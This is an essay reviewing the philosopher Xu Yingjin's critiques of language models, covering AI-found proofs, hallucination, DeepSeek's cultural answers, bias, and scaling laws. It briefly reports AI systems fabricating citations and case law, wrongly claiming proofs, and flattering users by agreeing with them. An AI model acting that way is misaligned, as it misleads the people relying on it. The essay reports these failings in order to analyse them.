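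In Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, nine mathematicians who checked the proof differ on how original it is. Arul Shankar credits the model with "original ingenious ideas". Thomas Bloom sees the proof as a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's grid that brings no powerful new geometric tools. Jacob Tsimerman had tried to build a counterexample from number systems himself, but he kept their complexity bounded and did not succeed. Melanie Matchett Wood thinks the right group of experts would have found the answer if asked to look for a counterexample. She also warns that the public doesn't see all the times an AI wrongly claimed a proof.

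So someone had thought of joining the two fields before the model did, but the model made the connection work without human help once it had the problem, which is already more than Xu's chief could do.

Timothy Gowers, another of the nine, was relieved that the result was a disproof. He could imagine a computer stumbling on a counterexample by trying lots of things, whereas a proof might have needed a major new idea. In October 2026 OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a famous open problem in theoretical computer science. It concerns puzzles with many constraints, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one fixes the value of the other. Roughly, the conjecture is that even a poor approximate solution to such a puzzle can be extremely hard to find (Quanta Magazine, *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof*, 2026).

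This proof contains a new construction, though it doesn't seem to depend on joining distant fields. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) quotes the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards a proof for years, as saying that the model's proof "invents a completely new bizarre code" and builds on it recursively. A code here is a way of writing out a solution with so much redundancy that a few random checks expose an error. The model's code differed from the two standard ones and from the one Moshkovitz had expected to work. The following month, as Aaronson (2026) reported in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis in 17.4 million lines of Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

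Xu's forecast has failed. He could fairly say that the ChatGPT he used in 2023 would never have done any of this, and that newer models get extra training on problems with checkable answers. But he derived the limit from how language models work in general. He might also say that a proof checker provides the sharp distinction between true and false that he finds missing in statistics. That is a better reply, although the unit distance model produced its proof in one go, and people checked it afterwards.

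One of Xu's complaints does still hold. He said in 2023 that ChatGPT is bad at telling what matters from what doesn't, and Moshkovitz calls the Unique Games paper "horribly written", with irrelevant citations and no explanation of why it can use earlier results despite known obstacles.

### Proteins, a beast and a bad accountant

The uses Xu reports from 2023 were more modest. Sun Siqi, a computational biologist at Fudan, asked ChatGPT how to improve AlphaFold 2, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins. It answered that the program was weak on proteins made of several chains and on proteins that interact with cell membranes. Sun then suggested extending the program to RNA. ChatGPT replied that RNA would need more steps and that there were far fewer high-resolution structures to train on, and it recommended building up the database and designing a new model. Sun's team compared these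 answers with those of human scientists and found them much the same.

Xu argues that ChatGPT was drawing on other scientists' complaints about AlphaFold, and that only a human could redraw the map to include RNA. But he doesn't report that anyone asked ChatGPT to suggest a new use for AlphaFold, so the example doesn't show that it would have failed to suggest this one.

Li Jianfeng, a chemist at Fudan, found that ChatGPT could write a usable program from a rough specification, such as the number of layers in a neural network and the type of input data. He also asked it whether an animal with a dog's head, a peacock's body, a cat's legs, a pig's nose and an elephant's tail could get through an office door two metres high and one and a half metres wide. ChatGPT estimated the sizes of the parts from the usual sizes of the animals and concluded that the animal would probably fit. Xu counts this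 as correct and seemingly very impressive. He doesn't mention that the answer he prints replaces the elephant's tail with its trunk and calls the trunk relatively small.

ChatGPT did worse on a simple question from Sun. If a company earned 3 million this year and lost 5 million last year, how much did it earn this year? The question states the answer, 3 million, but ChatGPT once subtracted the loss and got minus 2 million, and once subtracted a negative loss and got 8 million. Xu calls the second answer wildly wrong, though 8 million is how much better this year was than last.

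Either way, ChatGPT failed to ignore the information about last year. Xu thinks that "chain of thought", in which a model works through a problem in steps, makes this worse, because the model then tends to use every item in the question. This was a poor guess about where the technique would lead, since reasoning models such as o1 depend on it.

### Not knowing what it does not know

Xu traces hallucination to the same weakness. A system that can't exclude what is irrelevant also can't tell where its knowledge ends, so it lacks Socrates' awareness of his own ignorance. When Sun asked for recent papers on RNA folding, ChatGPT falsely claimed that a rival program had beaten AlphaFold in a prediction contest. It invented book titles when Xu asked about the Japanese philosopher Nishida Kitarō. A New York judge fined lawyers who submitted case law that ChatGPT had fabricated.

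Later research supports part of this diagnosis. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) also trace the problem to the statistics of pre-training. When a model can't tell a false statement from a true one, it will sometimes produce the false one. For example, a made-up title attributed to Nishida can look as plausible as a real one. But they think hallucination persists for another reason: most tests reward guessing.

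Suppose a model has a 30% chance of guessing a title correctly. If a right answer scores one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, guessing averages 0.3 points and is the better strategy. If a wrong answer loses a point, guessing averages 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4 points, so "I don't know" is better.

Developers can change the reward. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which models received a moderate reward for saying "I don't know". These models gave significantly fewer wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, and the larger ones performed best. This result is hard to reconcile with Xu's view that the statistical method itself prevents a model from recognising its ignorance.

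Xu was right that scale alone would not cure hallucination. Changing the reward is different from adding data or computing power, and *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that some baseline rate of hallucination is unavoidable. His reason for the forecast is weaker, because he was too quick to conclude that a language model can't learn when not to answer.

### Advice for scientists and for Chinese developers

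Xu gives researchers four rules:

- Know the field at an expert's level, so as to check each step of ChatGPT's reasoning.
- Verify any new information in several ways.
- Pick out the valuable points from its long-winded answers, since it won't highlight them.
- In specialised work such as programming, be able to check the result.

This is sensible advice, but it means that ChatGPT helps most where people have the least need for it. It also fits poorly with Xu's remark that the AlphaFold answers would help somebody less familiar with the field. His best case for ChatGPT is brainstorming, where he thinks it is less focused than an expert but often has good breadth.

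Xu makes four proposals for Chinese developers, including that they broaden their idea of an ethical model to cover brevity and honesty about ignorance. He praises MOSS, a Fudan model built with about a hundredth as many processors as ChatGPT. Its developers connected it to a search tool to check its answers against what it found online, which Xu says removed much of the hallucination problem. If so, a fairly ordinary addition like a search tool can largely fix a defect that he says scale cannot cure.

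Xu also argues that developers should fit their models to Chinese law and custom. He cites the Moral Machine experiment, which collected some 40 million decisions about whom a vehicle should spare. Respondents in the "Eastern" group cared less about the number of victims and more about whether the victims had obeyed traffic rules. Xu wants Chinese models to reflect the moral intuitions of ordinary Chinese people. In April he had accused ChatGPT of strengthening conventional opinion, and this proposal would probably have the same effect.

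His third and most original idea is a digital successor to the *Siku Quanshu*, the eighteenth-century imperial library. Chinese developers would struggle to match ChatGPT's training data because most scientific literature is in English, so he suggests training a model on decades of Chinese journals and scholarly books, with much less unvetted web text. It would be smaller than ChatGPT but broad enough to advise on interdisciplinary work. Vetted text should remove some errors, but a model can still invent footnotes even if all the footnotes in its training data are accurate.

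Xu wants China to pursue small-data AI as well, because Western countries are restricting its supply of advanced chips. NARS runs on ordinary computers, and he thinks a speech-recognition experiment proves how little it needs.

### 105 samples against 84,843

The experiment comes from *NUTS, NARS, and Speech* (van der Sluis 2024), which first appeared in conference proceedings in 2023. Xu reports the figures correctly. NUTS, a system based on NARS, reached 64% accuracy with 105 training samples, while a neural network called ANAM reached 93% with 84,843.

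The task was to identify a spoken word from a set of 35, and random guessing would succeed about 3% of the time. The 105 samples seem to be three recordings of each word, two labeled and one to identify, so NUTS learned from 70. Xu also overlooked a result that better supports his argument. With 20 examples of each word, or 700 in all, NUTS's accuracy rose to 90%, close to ANAM's score, and NUTS used less than a hundredth as much data.

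But it isn't clear how much NARS contributed to the result. When van der Sluis gave it the sound data directly, as 8,000 values per recording, it identified nothing. In a trial with artificial data, it succeeded with the help of a separate program that searched for the most similar earlier example, but processing one new example took 43 minutes. NUTS became fast only after van der Sluis used a random projection to compress each recording to four numbers. A simple program that picked the nearest match among those four numbers might have done about as well, and van der Sluis doesn't report trying one. No one trained ANAM on the same 105 samples either, which would have been the fair comparison.

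Accuracy also collapsed on some words, such as "bird" and "bed", and van der Sluis states that NUTS did not match existing performance with fewer resources. Xu nevertheless expects NARS to show a similar advantage over large language models in handling language, though telling two words apart is a much simpler task than explaining a sentence.

### The prize essay of 2024

In his Berggruen Institute essay, Xu returns to small data and criticizes language models more harshly. He compares training to Pavlov's conditioning of dogs, and asks whose values the trainer rewards. There is a correct answer to whether a photograph shows Brad Pitt, but not to whether a man is handsome or a conversation is provocative. Developers can settle such questions by choosing the training data, without telling the public how they chose. He also worries that a writer like Jaroslav Hašek, who insisted on writing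 in Czech, would go unnoticed in a digital world dominated by English, the main language of ChatGPT's training data.

The concern about hidden values is reasonable, but it applies equally to Xu's own proposal that Chinese developers adjust their models to local moral intuitions. Publishing the criteria would help in both cases, but he doesn't suggest it in either.

On understanding, Xu now cites the computer scientist Yann LeCun for the view that ChatGPT captures only statistical dependencies between input and output and has no real grasp of the external world. He presents LeCun's I-JEPA, which learns abstract representations of images, as an alternative to big data. I-JEPA is an odd choice for a critic of deep learning, because it is a deep neural network that its developers trained on more than a million images.

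## 2025: DeepSeek, alignment and the philosophy behind language models

In January 2025 DeepSeek, a start-up in Hangzhou, released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download for free. According to Huanqiu's *锚定AI普惠“新坐标”* (2025) ("Anchoring a 'New Coordinate' for Inclusive AI"), R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 in performance at a lower cost, and DeepSeek relied heavily on reinforcement learning with very little labelled data. By March some Chinese web portals, cloud platforms and government systems were using DeepSeek's models, as Xu's colleague Wang Xingfu (2025) noted in *AI 时代的技术突破与风险反思* ("Technical Breakthroughs and Reflections on Risk in the AI Age").

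Xu tried DeepSeek that spring and remained skeptical. *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* ("The Philosophical Challenge That the Alignment Problem Poses to DeepSeek"; Xu, 2025) starts from a difficulty with alignment, the task of making an AI system behave as people intend. People intend different things, so a developer has to decide whose values the system should follow.

Xu names the two existing answers after Chinese dynasties. The Zhou kings let local lords run their own territories, while the Qin emperor ruled everything from the centre. DeepSeek is the Zhou option because users can install the model on their own machines and train it to suit themselves, but they can also remove its safety mechanisms. ChatGPT is the Qin option because OpenAI keeps the model closed and decides what it may say. This makes tampering harder but imposes one crude set of values on everybody.

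The contrast is slightly overstated, since many people use DeepSeek through the company's own app, where the company sets the rules just as OpenAI does. But the dilemma is real. Xu wants a system that preserves cultural differences and still rejects extremely harmful ideas, including terrorism, xenophobia, separatism and subversion. He already takes a side on whose values count by including the last two, which are political offences in China. Many people elsewhere support a separatist party without harming anyone.

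### A cluster of girls and an unmarried woman

Chinese puts a measure word between a number and a noun, much like "herd" in "a herd of cattle". The measure word *cu* normally goes with things that grow in clusters, such as flowers. In the novel *The Builders*, Liu Qing used it for young women standing on the steps of a village grocery. Xu told ChatGPT that the word suggests an irregular, tightly packed group and so conveys how close the women are. ChatGPT answered that one cannot generalise, because cultures differ in how much personal space people want. Xu rightly calls this dull and beside the point. He thinks a rule against cultural bias kept ChatGPT from taking into account that the sentence was about China.

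DeepSeek did far better on 27 February 2025. It traced *cu* to clumps of plants, said the word gives the women the freshness of something growing, and drew a comparison with a line in the ancient *Book of Songs* that likens women to white flowers. Xu thought the answer worthy of a language specialist and attributes its quality to DeepSeek's larger share of Chinese text.

He may be right about that too, but ChatGPT's answer comes from a book he published in 2023, so he was comparing a new chatbot with one at least a year older. General progress in chatbots could explain the difference just as well. DeepSeek also supported its answer with a quotation from an ancient dictionary. Xu doesn't say whether he checked the quotation, although invented references had been one of his main complaints about ChatGPT.

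DeepSeek also did worse in a second comparison, in which Xu asked it and ChatGPT to continue a novel set at the end of the Han dynasty. DeepSeek turned members of a vulnerable group into villains for dramatic effect, and dropped that plot once he objected. ChatGPT avoided the problem in its first draft.

On 6 March Xu posed as an unmarried woman, past the usual age for marriage, who earns 20,000 yuan a month, owns her home, loves dogs and music, and is in no hurry to marry. He asked DeepSeek whether she should marry soon, as her parents want. DeepSeek advised her to put herself first. It said that if she woke up each morning looking forward to the day, her present life was right for her, and that she should keep her options open without idealising marriage or demonising single life. Xu finds this advice typically Western and liberal. DeepSeek never mentioned a duty to raise children or continue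 the community, and he concludes that Confucian ideas are hardly heard any more on the Chinese internet.

That is a lot to conclude from one answer. The woman he invented had told DeepSeek that she was content, so it may just have agreed with her. Xu himself accused ChatGPT of this sort of flattery in 2023. He could have asked again as a worried mother, or as a woman who takes Confucian duties seriously, to see whether the advice changed. Calling the answer a failure of alignment is also odd, because under the Zhou option a model is supposed to adapt to its user's values, and this user had given no sign of wanting a Confucian answer.

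### Prejudgement and prejudice

Xu resolves the dilemma by distinguishing two kinds of bias. A prejudgement is a rough classification that people apply to unfamiliar things to save mental effort. A prejudice is a prejudgement that people keep even when what they see strikingly contradicts it.

He takes the first idea partly from the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, who argued that readers need some expectations about a text to begin understanding it, and then correct those expectations. The rest comes from psychology. The anthropologist Robin Dunbar estimated that human brains evolved to keep track of about 150 acquaintances, so people need labels for everyone else. Labels can also work surprisingly well. Xu cites Gerd Gigerenzer's finding that German students beat American students at ranking American cities by population. A German who has heard of San Diego but not San Antonio guesses that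 San Diego is bigger, a shortcut that an American who knows both names can't use.

This definition is useful because it concerns how someone handles evidence, whatever the belief is about. It also suggests a test, which is to give the system a counterexample and see how it responds. Xu's best evidence comes from a test of this kind by Zhou Kankan's team at Singapore Management University, who studied models that match captions to pictures. In Xu's illustration, a model may expect couriers to be rushed and careless, but it should drop that expectation when the picture shows a courier politely handing over a parcel. He reports that most of the models could not make this kind of correction, but they were older and much simpler than DeepSeek.

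Xu's own tests don't fit the definition so well. The unmarried woman test gave DeepSeek no counterexample. In the Han novel test, Xu's objection was a counterexample, and DeepSeek changed the story in response, so by his definition its first draft was a prejudgement. Xu still counts the episode against DeepSeek because a human had to prompt the correction. But people also need something outside themselves to correct them. In Xu's favourite example, from *Romance of the Three Kingdoms*, the general Zhang Fei takes the strategist Kongming for a rustic nobody until Kongming wins a battle.

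The definition has another gap. A polite courier can count against the belief that couriers are careless, but it is much less clear what would count against the belief that a province should be independent or that a woman ought to marry. A system could revise all its factual beliefs perfectly and still be unable to determine which of the harmful doctrines Xu discusses it should reject.

### Rats, emperors and functionalism

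Xu blames the failures of language models on behaviourism, the school of psychology that studied only observable behaviour. A behaviourist can train a rat to press a lever when a light comes on by feeding it when it obeys and shocking it when it doesn't, without a theory of what goes on inside the rat. Xu thinks that engineers treat neural networks the same way. They compare the network's output with the one they wanted and use backpropagation as the punishment for errors.

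He contrasts this with Noam Chomsky's argument against the behaviourist B. F. Skinner that one stimulus can produce endlessly different responses, and only the contents of a mind explain which one occurs. An animal could learn to press a button whenever it saw the calligraphy of Emperor Huizong of the Song. A calligrapher who saw the same scroll might reflect that Huizong was a hopeless ruler, or suspect that the writing was by Emperor Zhangzong of the Jin, who imitated him closely. Only someone who had heard of Zhangzong's imitations could suspect this.

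Xu sees language models as the behaviourists' expensive reply to Chomsky. Their reply is that if behaviourism works only in a laboratory, they can turn the whole internet into one. He grants that pre-training could link the two emperors if enough documents mentioned them together. But a calligrapher can form the link from a single case that interests him, and Xu thinks a statistical system would overlook that case.

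The charge confuses how engineers train a network with what the training produces. Functionalism, the theory Xu recommends instead, defines a mental state by its causal links with inputs, outputs and other mental states. Fear of a dog, for instance, is the state that dogs tend to cause and that, combined with a wish to stay unhurt, makes a person back away. This definition doesn't exclude language models, which compute many layers of internal states between input and output, each affecting the next. Whether those states have the right causal links is a fair question, but the training method doesn't settle it. Natural selection also acts on organisms only through what they do, yet it produced humans, who have mental states.

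R1 is a good test because reinforcement learning resembles rewarding a rat for pressing a lever. Its developers rewarded correct final answers. In response, the model began writing longer chains of reasoning and checking its own steps, so rewarding behaviour changed the process that produced it.

### Memory, trust and LeCun's six modules

Xu prefers functionalism because it allows for memory, and therefore for a personal history. He adds that people weight what they remember by how much they trust the source, which is how a few counterexamples can overturn a settled view.

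NARS, the reasoning system he favours, records the share of the evidence that supports each belief. To illustrate his point with this measure, suppose Zhang Fei has ten pieces of evidence that Kongming is useless and none against. If the victory counts as one piece of evidence against, the share falls only from 1 to 10/11, about 0.91. If it counts as twenty pieces, the share falls to 10/30, about 0.33, and Zhang Fei changes his mind.

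The same weights can also help preserve a prejudice, however. Xu says that one community may trust fathers most and another teachers, which he regards as part of cultural diversity. If a man trusts only his father, and his father despises foreigners, he will give a foreigner's kindness almost no weight and go on despising foreigners himself. He is then prejudiced by Xu's definition, even though he has followed Xu's account of belief revision exactly.

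Xu says language models have something like working memory but almost no long-term memory. He still cites a limit of about 4,000 characters on what ChatGPT can handle at a time, though by 2025 newer models could handle far more. His better point is that whatever a user teaches a model is gone after the conversation, unless another program stores it and feeds it back in.

For a working design, Xu turns to Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, who had proposed an architecture with six modules:

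- Perception estimates the present state of the surroundings, attending only to what matters for the task.
- The world model fills in what perception missed and predicts several ways things might develop.
- The cost module calculates how much harm or expense an action would bring, now and later.
- The actor plans a sequence of actions that keeps this cost low.
- Short-term memory keeps track of perceived and predicted states and their costs.
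- The configurator adjusts all the others to the task in hand.

LeCun's list of modules does not include long-term memory, which Xu also finds missing in ChatGPT. Xu says that the configurator and the cost module presuppose one, a more charitable reading than he gives OpenAI. LeCun intended to train such modules by deep learning, as I-JEPA was, so Xu's charge of behaviourism would apply to them too.

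Xu has his own reservation about JEPA, LeCun's prediction method, which learns to predict the hidden part of a scene, as a person who sees somebody from behind imagines the face. JEPA works on images, and Xu thinks that racial prejudice and the like require abstract concepts, so a system limited to images could neither form such a prejudice nor correct it. He would therefore add NARS to do the abstract reasoning, but he doesn't explain how to connect the two. Most of that work would be converting between the long lists of numbers that JEPA produces and the formal-language sentences that NARS takes as input.

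### Hume's bricks

Xu's other 2025 article appeared in the August issue of the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*, which had received it in January, before the DeepSeek tests. In it, Xu traces language models to David Hume's empiricism. Hume thought the mind starts with impressions, such as the sight of a flame and the feeling of heat, and keeps fainter copies of them, which he called ideas. After flame and heat have occurred together often enough, the mind expects heat out of habit when it sees a flame.

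Xu compares tokens to impressions, and training to the repetition that forms habits. The resulting ideas correspond to word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a model. He explains embeddings with the example of a typesetter who has to find thousands of pieces of type quickly. The typesetter keeps common pieces within reach and puts related ones side by side, so a piece's position on the board shows which others are closely related to it.

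Xu's objection comes from Miki Kiyoshi, whose theory of imagination he had used in 2023. Miki held that habit changes the impressions that Hume said it links, because someone who has practised a skill perceives the materials differently from a beginner. Miki also thought Hume's idea of experience was too narrow, because it left out the world that people experience and act on.

Xu backs Miki with three findings from psychology. Under the Weber–Fechner law, equal steps in sensation need increasingly large steps in the physical stimulus, so nobody can manufacture impressions as identical units. In Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's anchoring effect, the first piece of evidence influences a judgement more than later ones. Irvin Rock argued that knowledge guides perception, so a Chinese reader's eyes move over a page of Chinese differently from a foreigner's.

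Xu admits that the first finding doesn't trouble developers, since a token is a digital label and is the same every time. The second is a strange thing to demand of a machine, because Tversky and Kahneman presented anchoring as a source of error. The third is the serious one, but the comparison to a typesetter's board is misleading, because a transformer, the kind of network behind ChatGPT and DeepSeek, starts with a fixed position for each token and then recalculates it from the surrounding text.

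In a toy version, each word is represented by two numbers, the first for money and the second for rivers. "Bank" starts at (0.5, 0.5), "river" at (0, 1) and "loan" at (1, 0). Suppose the model gives "bank" a weight of 0.6 and its neighbour a weight of 0.4. Next to "river", "bank" becomes 0.6 × (0.5, 0.5) + 0.4 × (0, 1) = (0.3, 0.7). Next to "loan", it becomes (0.7, 0.3). Real models use thousands of numbers and repeat a more complicated version of this step through dozens of layers. So the model doesn't work with unchanging bricks, and Miki's criticism of Hume doesn't apply to it on this point.

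Xu also complains that embeddings don't reflect the authority of a text and can't adjust to a sudden change of meaning. A Chinese emperor could force his subjects to stop using the characters in his name, and they adapted at once, without waiting for the statistics to shift. But developers favour some sources over others. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on the Wikipedia text about three times over, but on less than half of the filtered web text. Models can also pick up a new usage from a prompt. In 2020 GPT-3's developers showed it one made-up word used in a sentence, then told it that a "Gigamuru" was a Japanese musical instrument. It wrote a sensible sentence about getting a Gigamuru from an uncle. A model would apply an emperor's decree in the same way if it were in the prompt, but only until the end of the conversation.

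### How small is small data?

Xu cites Plato's *Meno* to show what people can do with little data. In the dialogue, an uneducated slave boy starts doing geometry after a few minutes of Socrates' questions. But the boy already speaks Greek and has spent years among objects with edges and corners.

Wu had used a similar idea in March 2025 to defend big data against Xu's earlier writings. In Husserl's phenomenology, every judgement has a "horizon", the background a person brings to it. This includes what the person knows about a thing before looking at it closely and the familiar world in which the thing appears. Wu concludes that the mind is a huge hidden database, so judgements that seem to rely on small data actually draw on a large store of it.

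This weakens the *Meno* example, but it doesn't make people and models equivalent. A child hears perhaps a hundred million words by adolescence, while DeepSeek trained V3, the model underlying R1, on 14.8 trillion tokens, over a hundred thousand times as much. If the rest of the child's background comes from the senses or from evolution, it isn't the sort of data developers have been collecting.

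Wu also thinks ChatGPT lacks two things it needs: a world model that stays unified as it absorbs new things, and a sense of time that connects what has just happened to what is about to happen. Without that sense of time, it has perfect recall but no motive of its own to recall anything. She is still impressed by an experiment in which Eric Schwitzgebel and his colleagues trained GPT-3 on the works of the philosopher Daniel Dennett and mixed its answers to ten questions with his. Wu reports that even Dennett experts couldn't reliably tell them apart. The experts did, however, pick Dennett's answer from the five options about half the time, compared with the 20% expected from guessing.

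Xu also disagrees about where the background comes from with Robert Long, a philosopher who wrote about empiricism in AI in the journal *Philosophical Studies*. Xu accuses Long of cheering on the empiricist revival with "theoretical arrogance". Long contrasts empiricism with nativism, the view that much of the mind's structure is innate. Xu thinks the proper opponent is rationalism, and that Long neglects what German idealists, phenomenologists and pragmatists said against Hume. This is a reasonable point about the history of philosophy. But an engineer has to decide how much structure to build in and how much to let the system learn, which is the question nativists ask about the mind. Xu's own plan to build in separate modules is an answer to that question.

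### What would have happened otherwise

Xu also argues that both poetry and science depart from the statistical average. Poets look for the unexpected phrase, while scientists ask what would happen under conditions that may never have occurred, so existing data may not contain the answer. He thinks language models are bad at both, and he connects this with hallucination.

Another article in the same issue takes a different view of counterfactuals. It uses the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-rung "ladder of causation". On the first rung, a person notices that storms follow a falling barometer. On the second, she works out that pushing the needle down won't cause a storm. On the third, she asks whether yesterday's storm would have come if the barometer had been broken, and sees that it would. Pearl held that a system that only learns associations stays on the first rung. According to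 the editor's note, the article argues that language models perform tasks from the higher rungs even though nobody built a causal model into them. The article still leaves a role for explicit causal models alongside language models. Its position is more careful than Xu's because it separates what the models can do from how they do it.

### Whether a language model is a technology

Xu claims that language models are something like a technology, but not fully one. Miki defined technology broadly, as any means to a definite end, but he distinguished it from myth, which people can believe without knowing why. A builder, for example, should be able to explain why he chose a wall over a ditch. Xu thinks the makers of language models cannot explain why their method works or whom it is for.

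On the first point, he expects them to cite scaling laws, which relate a model's error to its size, the amount of training text and the computing power. Xu compares these three factors to the size of a steel furnace, the amount of ore and the cost of smelting, and compares the error to the scrap rate. He says everyone agrees that bigger is better, but they disagree about what to enlarge. He reports that Jared Kaplan's team at OpenAI found the size of the model about three times as important as the amount of text, while Jordan Hoffmann's team at DeepMind found the two about equally important.

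Kaplan's team and Hoffmann's team disagree about how much of any added computing power should go to a bigger model and how much to more text. Kaplan's team found that the best model size grows roughly as C^0.73, where C is the computing power, and the amount of text as C^0.27. Xu's "three times" is roughly the ratio of those exponents. By this estimate, a developer with ten times the computing power should make the model 5.4 times bigger and use 1.9 times as much text. Hoffmann's team put both exponents at about 0.5, so model size and the amount of text should each grow about 3.2 times.

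Xu concludes that no mature science would tolerate such sloppiness, and that the "law" may be only a curve fitted after the fact. But researchers had explained much of the conflict before he submitted the article. In 2024 Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song attributed most of it to two choices by Kaplan's team: they left some parameters out of the count, and they used small models, where the omission matters most. Another group that year pointed to differences in how the two teams set up their training runs. With these corrected, the results are close to Hoffmann's.

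A proper law can also contain a badly measured constant. Newton published his law of gravitation in 1687, and physicists had no good value for its constant until after Henry Cavendish's experiment of 1798. Xu is more convincing when he says that scaling laws describe a regularity without explaining it. That makes them poor theory, but something can be a technology before anyone can explain it. Doctors prescribed aspirin for seventy years before anyone knew how it worked.

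On the question of whom the models serve, Xu cites Fernando Diaz and Michael Madaio, who argue that developers often judge their models on data from particular platforms, whose users don't represent the population. A model can then improve on average while getting worse for some groups. This is a good reason to test models with more kinds of people, but it doesn't show that the models have no purpose, since a dictionary also serves people its publisher never surveyed.

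Xu does not rule out general AI. John Searle argued that even a program with perfect command of language would have no mind, but Xu says that accepting Miki's philosophy does not require accepting this. In his view, a future machine could qualify as general AI if its makers knew whom it was for and built it on a theory of the mind with a richer notion of experience than Hume's. He thinks language models only revive Hume's theory in digital form, and that this approach may have to change once they have used up the easily available text on the internet. The journal received the article on 13 January 2025, a week before DeepSeek released R1, whose gains in reasoning came largely from training on problems with checkable answers.
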